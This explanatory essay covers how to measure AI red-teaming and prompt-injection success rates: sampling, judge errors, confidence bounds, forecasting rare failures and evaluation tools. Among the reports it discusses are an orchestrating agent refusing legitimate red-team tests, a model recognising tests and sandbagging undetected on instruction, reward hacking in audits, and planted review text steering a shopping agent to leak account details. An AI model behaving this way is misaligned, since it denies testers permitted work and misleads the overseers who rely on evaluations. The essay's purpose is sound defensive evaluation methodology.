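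The contest's success rates ran from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They are harder to interpret because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the totals. Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to a single message, because the attackers saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rates average the attempts of beginners and experts, so an expert could succeed more often. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan broke through the same model's safeguards on 4.7% of first attempts, about nine times the contest's rate. The scenarios may have differed too, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole gap.

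### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to illustrate the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. These rates describe only the patients in the trial, so researchers who claim that the treatment improves survival in general are making an inference about other patients. To call the treatment better, they also have to show that survival is the right measure, since side effects and cost might matter too. If they had measured survival after two years for one group and three for the other, the comparison would be invalid however large the trial was.

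An attack success rate has the same structure. The tester observes some attempts and uses them to estimate a probability for a wider population of goals and attacks. This probability depends on the threat model and also on how the tester combines several attempts at one goal. If *p* is the chance that a single attempt at a goal succeeds, and attempts are independent, two common versions are:

Success with one try = average of *p* over all goals

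Success within *k* tries = average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over all goals

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately measures its own probability (measurement validity). A significance test shows only whether chance could explain the difference between the rates, so it checks neither condition.

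### When one attack gets more tries

Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on a Llama 2 model. One attack had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the first was more effective.

The first attack collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per goal. A scoring model chose the most promising reply, and the attack succeeded if the judge accepted that one. The second attack took 500 steps to improve a string of text, then collected a single reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The difference between the two success rates, 89% and 31%, therefore doesn't show which attack is better. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the second attack's 500 intermediate strings.

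Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 replies per request under every setting. With a single reply, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

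They also sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each with very random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on this model, the best had reached 88% and most had stayed below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, an attack that gets 50 tries should clearly beat sending the plain request 50 times before anyone credits the attack's design. These models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but more tries give a request more chances to succeed on any model.

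Two attacks can also have the same success rate with one try and very different rates with many. In this invented example, attack A has a 1% chance of success per try on every goal. Attack B has a 10% chance per try on one goal in ten and no chance on the others.

| Tries per goal | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |

Real results fall between these patterns. Gray Swan's benchmark gave these figures for Opus 4.5:

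| Tries | Measured success rate | Expected if every try had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly than the expected one, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Newer models have lower rates, but the number of attempts still matters. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Both figures are correct, but the first alone could make the model seem ten times safer than the second would.

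Allowing more tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. With one try, the random text changes used in Best-of-N did worse than a method called ADV-LLM, but with 15 tries they did better.

Feng and colleagues also predict the success rate for a large number of tries from a small one. They assume that the chances of success for different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If *R*(*n*) is the share of goals that fall within *n* tries, then for large numbers of tries:

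*R*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *R*(*n*)) × (*n* ÷ *N*)^α

The value of α comes from the number of successes at each goal. A small α means that many of the remaining goals are very hard to reach. If the attacker reaches 40% of goals within 100 tries, the predicted success rate for 1,000 tries is 76% with an α of 0.4, but only 52% with an α of 0.1.

Using 100 tries per goal, the researchers predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (Their introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.) These error figures apply only to the same attacker, target, judge and kind of goal. The method counts every flagged reply as a success, so the prediction includes the judge's false alarms.

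### Comparable goals and equal errors

A success rate can also mislead when the requests don't test what the conclusion claims. Several of the 160 requests in that comparison of 17 jailbreaks asked harmless questions, such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten requests on political activities and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. An attack's success rate of more than 80% in this category is little evidence that the models were unsafe, because many of the requests might have been fine to answer.

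Even with good goals and equal numbers of tries, two equally vulnerable systems can look different if the judge errs differently on each. In an example from the same researchers, both systems really fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. The TPR and FPR below follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
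| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

A buyer would probably choose System A, even though only the judge's mistakes differ. Similarly, in a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, switching judges reversed the order of two real models. A rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack.

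### When no attempt succeeds

Suppose the lamp shop draws 300 attempts at random from a large collection of attacks, and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, and higher rates make the result even less likely. The 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. For *n* attempts without a success, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

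| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound | Failures in a million similar attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, so the true rate may be much lower or even zero. But a true rate of 0.1% would also produce no successes in 300 attempts about 74% of the time, and it would produce about 1,000 successes in a million attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. That seems right for any product that attackers can try a million times.

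The 1% bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the shop's 300 attempts are 30 rewordings of each of ten requests, and rewording never changes the outcome, the shop has made only ten independent tests, and the upper bound rises to 26%. A judge that misses failures also raises the bound. If it catches only half of them, 300 attempts without a flag are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

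The bound applies only to attempts drawn from the same population. For example, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. But when the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Anthropic's July 2026 tests of Opus 5 again found no successful attacks, this time in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of the tasks that people give browser agents, the upper bound on the share of tasks where an attack succeeds would be about 2.3%, for attackers of the same strength. Trying many attacks in each scenario would give better evidence about those 129, but it wouldn't increase the number of scenarios. The result is impressive, but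 129 scenarios are far too few to show that the problem is solved.

### An attacker that adapts

An attacker who studies the target doesn't draw messages at random. Suppose one unusual phrase always gets the lamp-shop assistant to promise a refund, and the phrase appears in one message in 10,000. A random sample of 300 messages would miss it about 97% of the time. The 1% bound would still be correct for random messages, but a customer who discovered the phrase could succeed every time and tell others.

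Testing more random messages would help only slowly, because the customer is looking for the messages that the sample is likely to miss. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

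When an adaptive attack fails, the tester learns that this attacker didn't succeed with this much time and information. That result is more useful than 300 failed messages from an old list, especially if the attacker has broken similar targets before. But the tester can't calculate an upper bound for all attackers from it, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

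A tester can learn more from messages that seem to fail by estimating how close each one comes to success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this idea to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test:

1. They collect a few hundred or a thousand messages of the kind that users are expected to send.
2. For each message, they estimate the probability that it produces the bad behaviour, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of a specific bad reply.
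3. They take the ten messages with the highest probabilities and fit a curve to them.
4. They extend the curve to estimate how dangerous the worst message would be among many more.

If *p*(*n*) is the probability for the worst of about *n* messages, the curve has this form:

−ln *p*(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*B*)

The method estimates *A* and *B* from the test. Suppose the lamp shop finds that the worst of 100 messages gets a refund promise once in 10,000 replies, and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 1,000 replies. The left-hand side has then fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it keeps falling by a quarter with every tenfold increase, the forecast is:

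| Number of messages | Forecast probability for the worst message |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using up to 100,000 model-written requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. The average error corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been much further off.

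A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method, which fits a curve to the ten worst messages, underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the messages did so 72% of the time.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but doesn't cover other ways of giving the same help. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled full replies and looked for a telltale keyword. They predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of these predictions were correct.

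The researchers also used forecasts to choose between a cheap attacking model that could write many requests and an expensive one that could write fewer. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

This is good evidence that a test without visible failures can still give a rough warning. It is weaker evidence about a product with millions of users, because the largest forecasts covered only 1,000 times as many requests as the test. Jones and colleagues also kept the kind of request the same and didn't let attackers adapt, so the lamp shop's forecast could be wrong if a group of customers tried something new.

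### People and programs as testers

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares manual and automated attacks on Crucible, a website where people try to extract secrets from language models or make them break other rules. The data covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. People who used automation solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for people who didn't.

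The site could verify a solution exactly, so judge errors probably don't explain the gap, but the number of attempts might. Automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, eight attempts would succeed at least once about 8% of the time and 472 about 99% of the time, even if the program's messages were no better than a person's.

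How the researchers identified automation adds to the problem. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier that relied most on the number of requests. They also counted anyone who used automation at any point in a puzzle as an automated attacker. Some of the "automation advantage" may therefore come from persistence.

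Users also chose their own methods. Few people write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes, which helps explain why successful manual solutions were faster. People who can write such programs may also be better attackers. The study does show that automation makes it easier to keep trying. One program extracted its secret on the 614th attempt, and few people would have continued that long by hand.

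Part of GPT-Red's lead over people also came from extra tries. A fair comparison would give both sides the same goals, access, number of queries and judge. It should also report the time and money each side spent, because a query limit favours people, who think longer about each message, while a time limit favours programs.

Public contests are large but don't make this comparison either. The challenge in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) let people attack 22 models through direct messages and planted text. Such contests can show what many motivated people find in a few weeks, but not what a program would have found in the same scenarios. The results also depend on who takes part.

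The number of people skilled at attacking models may be shrinking. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that attacks on agents now take more technical skill than attacks on chatbots did in 2024. Gray Swan's chief executive told him that fewer people are able and willing to carry them out. The company launched a contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios every week until 2 November. If attacks succeed less often in this contest than in earlier ones, stronger models could explain the drop, but so could a smaller pool of experts.

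### The model and the product around it

Developers often test a model without the filters and monitoring used in the product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests of this kind and notes that the product has additional safeguards. Such testing helps a developer learn what would happen if a filter failed, but it doesn't measure the product's failure rate.

VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 alone and 2.09% with safeguards. In the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A persistent attacker can therefore still succeed often against the complete product, even if single attempts rarely do.

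Instructions also affect how a model handles harmful requests. Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 5 that the model handled these requests better on the company's website, where it has standing safety instructions, than through the developer interface without them. The lamp shop would probably use the developer interface with its own instructions.

A product can also be *more* vulnerable than the model was in a laboratory test. The product may give the model access to customers' emails or payment records, and each of these gives attackers another place to plant text and lets them do more damage. If the shop connects its assistant to a refund system, it should test the two together, even if the developer's results for the model are excellent.

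### Targets that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will have a lower failure rate in the test than in real use.

The size of the effect depends on how much the assistant's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and awareness alone doesn't show that it changes. If the lamp-shop assistant recognises 41.1% of tests, the worst case is that it never fails in those. Only about 177 of 300 attempts would then be informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate after no failures would rise from 1% to 1.7%. If the assistant fails in 2% of the tests it doesn't recognise, the shop would measure a failure rate of about 1.2%.

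A tester can't simply discard the attempts in which the model mentions a test. The remaining attempts may cover easier or more ordinary requests, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI's system card acknowledges the second problem. Its measure of "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored, covers only what Astra writes in its chain of thought, the working text it produces before answering.

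The card also reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers told it to try. This makes a clean result from the monitor weaker evidence that the model was doing its best, though it doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

More realistic tests should help, because they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks represent normal use better than invented ones, but they contain few deliberate attacks, so this result is mainly evidence about how the model behaves when nobody is trying to mislead it.

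### How developers word their results

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised it several times that month. Much of its wording is careful. The card warns that error rates on its difficult test conversations don't represent average use. For attacks that unfold over several messages, it reports results by the attacker's budget and counts the model as successful only if the model resists every attempt. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data.

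In a separate post about Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests "on our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations", compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The quoted phrase shows readers that the rate applies to a particular set of attacks rather than to all jailbreaks, but they can't tell from it how the models would have done on a different set.

The card calls Astra's resistance to direct prompt injection "saturated" at 99.99%, which means the test has become too easy to show further improvement. Stronger attacks might still work, and at that rate about 100 in a million attacks of the same kind would succeed. Resistance to indirect injection is 99.79%, so about 2,100 in a million would succeed. Both figures come from tests based on GPT-Red, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the figures are better evidence about that family of attacks than about other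 kinds.

Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the limitations in the card's alignment section. It wrote in the change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The card's overview still states that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and refers readers to the alignment section for the limitations.

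## Designing a probing framework

Suppose the lamp shop's owner wants to know where and how often her assistant promises refunds, repairs or discounts that the shop's policy doesn't allow. She has $2,000. Each attempt costs 10 cents in model fees, and having a person read and label a conversation costs $2. These prices, like the shop's failure rates, are invented.

### Purpose, threat model and cells

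Her two questions need separate tests. In discovery, the attacker looks for faults to fix, so it can learn from every reply and return to whatever works. In measurement, the shop estimates a failure rate, so it sets the attacks and the number of tries beforehand and excludes any cases used in discovery. She spends $1,000 on each. If she spent all the money on discovery, she would get a longer list of faults but couldn't tell whether her repairs helped with anything not on the list. Spending it all on measurement would give her a more precise rate but fewer examples to learn from.

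Her threat model is a customer who can use only the chat window and sends at most five messages. An attacker who could also read the assistant's standing instructions would find more faults, but the shop would waste time fixing some that no customer could trigger. Her threat model would be too weak if the shop later let the assistant read emails, because tests through the chat window would miss instructions planted in those emails.

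The owner crosses four topics (refunds, deliveries, warranties and discounts) with two kinds of customer (confused and insistent), which makes eight cells. The measurement budget covers 59 labelled attempts in each. If none of the 59 succeeds, the 95% upper bound on that cell's failure rate is about 5%. Forty cells would show finer patterns, but each would get only 11 attempts, and the bound would rise to about 24%. A model writes a separate goal for every attempt, and the owner reads the list. Rewording five goals per cell would save her some reading, but the attempts would no longer be independent.

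### Attacker, filter, criterion and judge

The attacker is a general-purpose model that receives one goal and one cell at a time. During discovery, it revises its messages based on the assistant's replies. During measurement, it writes all its messages in advance so that every version of the assistant gets the same ones. The measured rate therefore gives little information about customers who adapt their messages to the replies. Training a special attacker would probably uncover more faults, but the expense is justified only for a company that tests often.

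A validity filter removes attempts that never tested the assistant, because the message strayed from its goal or the connection failed. Otherwise, these attempts can count as good behaviour. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the attacking model wrote its commands as plain text, so no test took place. The run received the lowest score on the scale, as a perfectly behaved target would. The filter should check the message before it is given the reply, or it may discard attempts just because they failed. A strict filter also rejects strange attacks, which may be the most useful ones in discovery, so the owner reads some of the rejects.

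Of the four meanings of success, she chooses the one closest to text that could cause harm, because the assistant can't issue payments. As before, a reply fails if a reasonable customer would take it as a commitment that the policy doesn't allow. Counting only explicit promises would make labelling faster and more consistent, but would miss vague reassurances that a customer might later rely on. She also sends some ordinary questions about returns and counts how many the assistant refuses to answer, to check whether it is too cautious.

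The judge is a model from a different family than the attacker and the assistant. It is given the goal, the criterion and the whole conversation. Using three judges would triple the fees and remove only the false alarms they don't share. The designer also has to check that the judge won't refuse to grade the conversations. Slater and colleagues started with Claude Sonnet 5, which refused so often that they replaced it with a panel of three open models.

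### The human audit sample

People should label replies without seeing the judge's verdict, or they may defer to it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a small check of this kind. For each of three judges, reviewers read ten conversations: four the judge had flagged, three it hadn't, and three borderline cases. They saw the conversation and the rubric but not the verdict or the target's name.

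For one judge, the reviewers agreed with only seven of the ten verdicts, and the researchers attributed the disagreements to human misreading of the rubric. Ten cases can be enough to reveal a confusing rubric, but they are far too few to estimate an error rate. Even in a random sample, seven agreements out of ten would be compatible with a true agreement rate of about 40% to 89%. The researchers say they wanted to detect serious miscalibration, not to obtain a tight bound.

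The lamp shop's audit also has to suit the purpose of the test. In discovery, people mainly read flagged replies because they want confirmed faults, while in measurement they read a random sample of all replies.

### Splitting the budget

Suppose the assistant really fails in 2% of attempts, and the judge still has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. The table shows four ways to spend $1,000. For the last column, we assume that people label a random sample of the attempts without using the judge.

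| Attempts | Human labels | Replies flagged | Confirmed failures if people read the flags | Margin around 2% if people read a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 536 | 27 | ±2.7 points |
| 4,200 | 290 | 281 | 76 | ±1.6 points |
| 2,000 | 400 | 134 | 36 | ±1.4 points |
| 472 | 472 | 32 | 8 | ±1.3 points |

Discovery works best with about 15 attempts per label, because the judge flags one reply in 15. More attempts would produce more flagged replies than the readers can label, and fewer would leave them with too few. Setting aside 50 labels for unflagged replies would reduce the confirmed failures from 76 to about 69, but this seems worthwhile because those labels could reveal a common kind of promise that the judge always misses.

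Measurement works best when people read every reply used in the estimate. Adding the judge's verdicts on unread replies doesn't help, because the judge is wrong on 5.1% of replies and only 2% are failures. Suppose the shop makes 4,200 attempts, has people label 290 at random, and subtracts from the judge's failure rate the amount by which it overstated failures in that sample. The margin of error would be about ±2.5 points, compared with ±1.6 from the 290 labels alone.

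The answer changes if failures are common. At a true rate of 20%, reading all 472 replies gives a margin of ±3.6 points, while making 2,260 attempts, labelling 387 of them at random and applying the same correction gives ±2.8 points. The best split is then about six attempts per label, or 29 if each label needs a specialist at $50 per label. The owner can find out whether failures are common by labelling a pilot sample of 50 replies, which would usually contain about one failure at a 2% rate and ten at 20%.

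### Keeping the measurement clean

Reusing messages from discovery is the simplest way to spoil the measurement. The owner will have repaired the assistant against those messages, so they will work less often even if similar ones still succeed. She therefore hides the measurement cases from whoever makes the repairs and shares only the totals, so that she can use the same cases before and after a repair. Once somebody has used a case to fix the assistant, it is useful only for checking that the old fault hasn't come back.

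She also has to fix the other test conditions, including the model versions, the instructions, the number of tries and the cutoff. Background material can matter as much as the instructions. Slater and colleagues tested this by varying the background material they gave the auditor model in Petri, Anthropic's testing tool. The behaviour that changed most was reward hacking, which in their tests meant using unintended workarounds to finish impossible coding tasks. They ran most combinations of auditor, target and background material 20 times and scored the behaviour from 1 to 10.

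Giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pairing of auditor and target. Giving it records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1 for another. Most of that increase also appeared when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract, so the auditor probably learned more about what to look for than about how this target behaves. The researchers found no consistent effect on the two other behaviours they tested. But a tester who updated the auditor's notes between two measurements could easily mistake the resulting change in score for an improvement in the target.

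### The log and the report

For every attempt, the log should include the basic record, the cell, the human labels, the versions of all the models, the random settings, the filter's decision and any refusal by the attacker or the judge. It should keep unflagged conversations too, even though they take up more space, so that researchers can later apply a new criterion to them.

The report presents the two tests separately, because a combined score, though easier to read, would rise whenever the discovery attacker improved. The discovery part lists each confirmed fault and how often it recurs when the shop repeats the conversation ten times. The measurement part gives the rate with its interval, the threat model, the number of tries and the share of invalid attempts. Readers need these details before comparing the rate with another. This part also gives the rate for each cell, because an average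 that weights all eight cells equally isn't the rate customers will encounter if most of them ask about refunds.

### How existing tools divide the work

The shop doesn't have to build all of this itself. Existing tools differ mainly in how much they leave to the tester.

| Tool | What the tester does | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Chooses from ready-made probes | Sends the attacks and checks replies with detectors |
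| PyRIT | Combines attack methods, message converters and scorers | Runs the resulting workflow |
| Petri | Describes a scenario and what to score | An auditor model plays it out and a judge scores it |
| Dreadnode's agent | States an objective in plain language | Chooses the attacks, runs them and writes up the findings |

*Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) presents NVIDIA's open-source scanner as a tool developers can run immediately on hardware they already own. Its ready-made probes make it easy to repeat a test after each update. But they don't cover the shop's refund policy, so the owner would have to write her own probes and a detector for promises. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman et al., 2026) notes that such scanners most prominently report an attack success rate, so a detector's mistakes directly affect that figure.

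Microsoft's PyRIT can run conversations over several turns and handle images, audio and video as well as text. Its scorers can give yes-or-no verdicts, ratings or categories. The shop could specify each step of an attack, which would give it close control over what it tests. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) object that operators need to know which attacks suit a target and how to combine the parts. They work for Dreadnode, which makes a competing tool, although Dheekonda also helped create PyRIT.

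### Petri and its judges

A Petri test begins with a "seed", a plain-language instruction to the auditor. The shop's seed might ask for a customer who wants a refund on a lamp bought six weeks ago and grows more insistent. The tester also needs a rubric. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses one in which 1 means a clear refusal, 2 to 4 a refusal that still gives some help, 5 to 7 meaningful partial help, and 8 to 10 concrete help. The judge scores the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation, so a longer conversation has more chances to score high.

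Anthropic designed the original version of Petri to pick out the most concerning transcripts for people to review, which suits discovery. The current version, 3.0, has an optional component called Dish that can test the target with its real system prompt and the software it is deployed with. Anthropic has also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool for examining one chosen behaviour in depth.

Petri's scores are less suitable as failure rates. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors ran 181 seeds against each target, and three judges scored the 362 transcripts. According to the post, the scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with one another, because the absolute values depend on a largely arbitrary mix of seeds. The lamp shop could partly solve this by choosing seeds in proportion to what its customers ask.

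More realistic scenarios can also change what a test measures. Anthropic rewrote some of the seeds and added a classifier that made the auditor redo implausible moves. Together, these cut the median rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by 47.3%. But some models also took less unprompted initiative, apparently because they missed opportunities for misbehaviour that were less obvious in the new scenarios. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real codebases, instructions and tool definitions. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in reward hacking. Slater and colleagues, however, found less reward hacking with a codebase, so the effect probably depends on the models and the scenario.

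Neither the Petri 2.0 post nor the 3.0 announcement reports how often the judges agree with people. Slater and colleagues measured agreement among their three judges and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75 across the three behaviours. This agreement is moderate and doesn't show that the judges are accurate, so the shop would still need human labels on its own transcripts.

### Letting an agent choose the tests

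Dreadnode's agent automates the most work. Dheekonda and colleagues gave it 68 goals involving harmful content and bias, and it ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a mid-size open model from April 2025. The run took about three hours, and nobody wrote any code. The reported success rate was 85%.

That 85% rate is hard to reconcile with the study's own breakdown. Of the 674 attacks, the judge labelled 401 as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals, so only 62% succeeded even partly. The 85% comes from counting 573 "findings", at least 152 of which must have been refusals. These are probably the 152 findings that the system rated low severity, because the other 421 findings equal the number of full and partial successes combined.

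The success rates for the three attack types were 96%, 100% and 100%. These can't average to 85%, so they probably count goals instead of attacks. The agent skipped many combinations. Trying every goal with all three attack types and all five message variants would have taken 1,020 attacks, so the attack types may not have been tested on the same goals with the same variants.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The researchers acknowledge that such judges can misclassify replies, and their system lets a person correct any label and recalculates the totals. They did not formally compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. The case is good evidence that an agent can run a large test quickly, but it is weak evidence of how often Llama Scout fails, and we can learn little from it about current frontier models.

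The agent also doesn't always follow the tester's directions. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda says that the orchestrating model sometimes refuses to assemble a legitimate test because it treats the objective as harmful. Models with strong safety training refuse to write attacks in sensitive areas such as self-harm. The agent is therefore hardest to steer on some of the most serious risks, and an empty cell may only mean that the agent refused to run the test.

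Slater and colleagues had a similar problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor in tests of whether agents follow harmful instructions. The provider flagged the auditor's requests as a possible cybersecurity risk and refused them, except when the auditor had a codebase to work from. The researchers left that auditor's results out of the analysis. If they had kept the completed runs, they would have compared conditions with very different amounts of missing data.

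### Testing the tester

If a test finds nothing, either the assistant is robust or the test is weak. The owner can learn which is more likely by running her framework on targets with known faults.

She could make 20 copies of the assistant and plant a different fault in each, such as an instruction to promise a refund whenever a customer mentions a birthday present. If every planted promise contains a code word, a program can detect when an attack has triggered the fault. She would then see which faults the attacker failed to trigger and which triggered faults the judge failed to flag. With 200 attempts per copy, this would cost $400.

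If the framework triggers and flags 14 of the 20 planted faults, its detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. The planted faults should range from ones that almost any complaint triggers to ones that need an unusual message. The framework may still find a smaller share of natural faults, because they may not follow neat rules as planted faults do.

A known-safe target tests the judge for false alarms. It could be a program that answers every message with one of several hundred staff-checked replies, including warm apologies and correct explanations of the returns policy. Any flag the judge raises is then a false alarm. A program that always said "I can't help with that" would be easier to build, but almost any judge would pass that test.

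Repeating a run without changing anything shows how much the results vary. With 472 attempts and a true failure rate of 2%, chance alone would put most runs between about 0.7% and 3.3%. If repeated runs differ by much more, something other than chance is affecting the results. The owner can check the judge without running new attacks by having it label the same conversations again.

*GreyZone*, released in November 2026, applies the idea of testing the tester to commercial and open-source services. Zhou and colleagues built adapters that connect four of them (Promptfoo, Dreadnode, PyRIT and DeepTeam) to its ten applications. Each of the 46 scenarios fixes six things:

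- the application and the agents in it
- its state at the start
- the security policy
- the violation that the attacker has to cause
- what the attacker can access and how many messages it may send
- the check that decides whether the violation happened

Each service can attack in its own way, but an independent check determines whether the attack succeeded. The benchmark stores the service's own verdict separately, so researchers can see where the two disagree. Five scenarios use an online shop, where the attacker can plant text in product reviews, listings, invoices or notes. In one, a third-party seller posts a review designed to make a shopper's agent email out the shopper's account and order details.

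So far, the researchers have reported only the two Promptfoo trials, one of which succeeded. They plan to compare more services and have set up a public leaderboard, but two trials can't show which service is best or how reliable any of them is. The scenarios also have no planted faults, so if all four services fail in one scenario, nobody will know whether they missed a weakness or there was none to find. Adding a deliberately weakened version of each application would help to tell these cases apart.

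### The OWASP manual

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes software security guidance, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It covers models, applications and agents, and calls for reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. The persistence phase examines whether an attack can outlast a single chat, for example by corrupting an agent's memory. The lamp shop's framework has no such phase, but would need one if the shop's assistant began to remember customers.

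It is less clear how far the manual deals with judge error. OWASP's summary doesn't mention it. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft that went out for public comment in July. The draft's metrics included the attack success rate, recall, the false positive rate and pass@k, which is normally the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. A tester who measured the judge's recall (its true positive rate) and false positive rate could correct the attack success rate for the judge's errors. But the same two metrics can describe how well a product's filters detect attacks, and NeuralTrust doesn't say whether the draft applies them to the judge or the filters.

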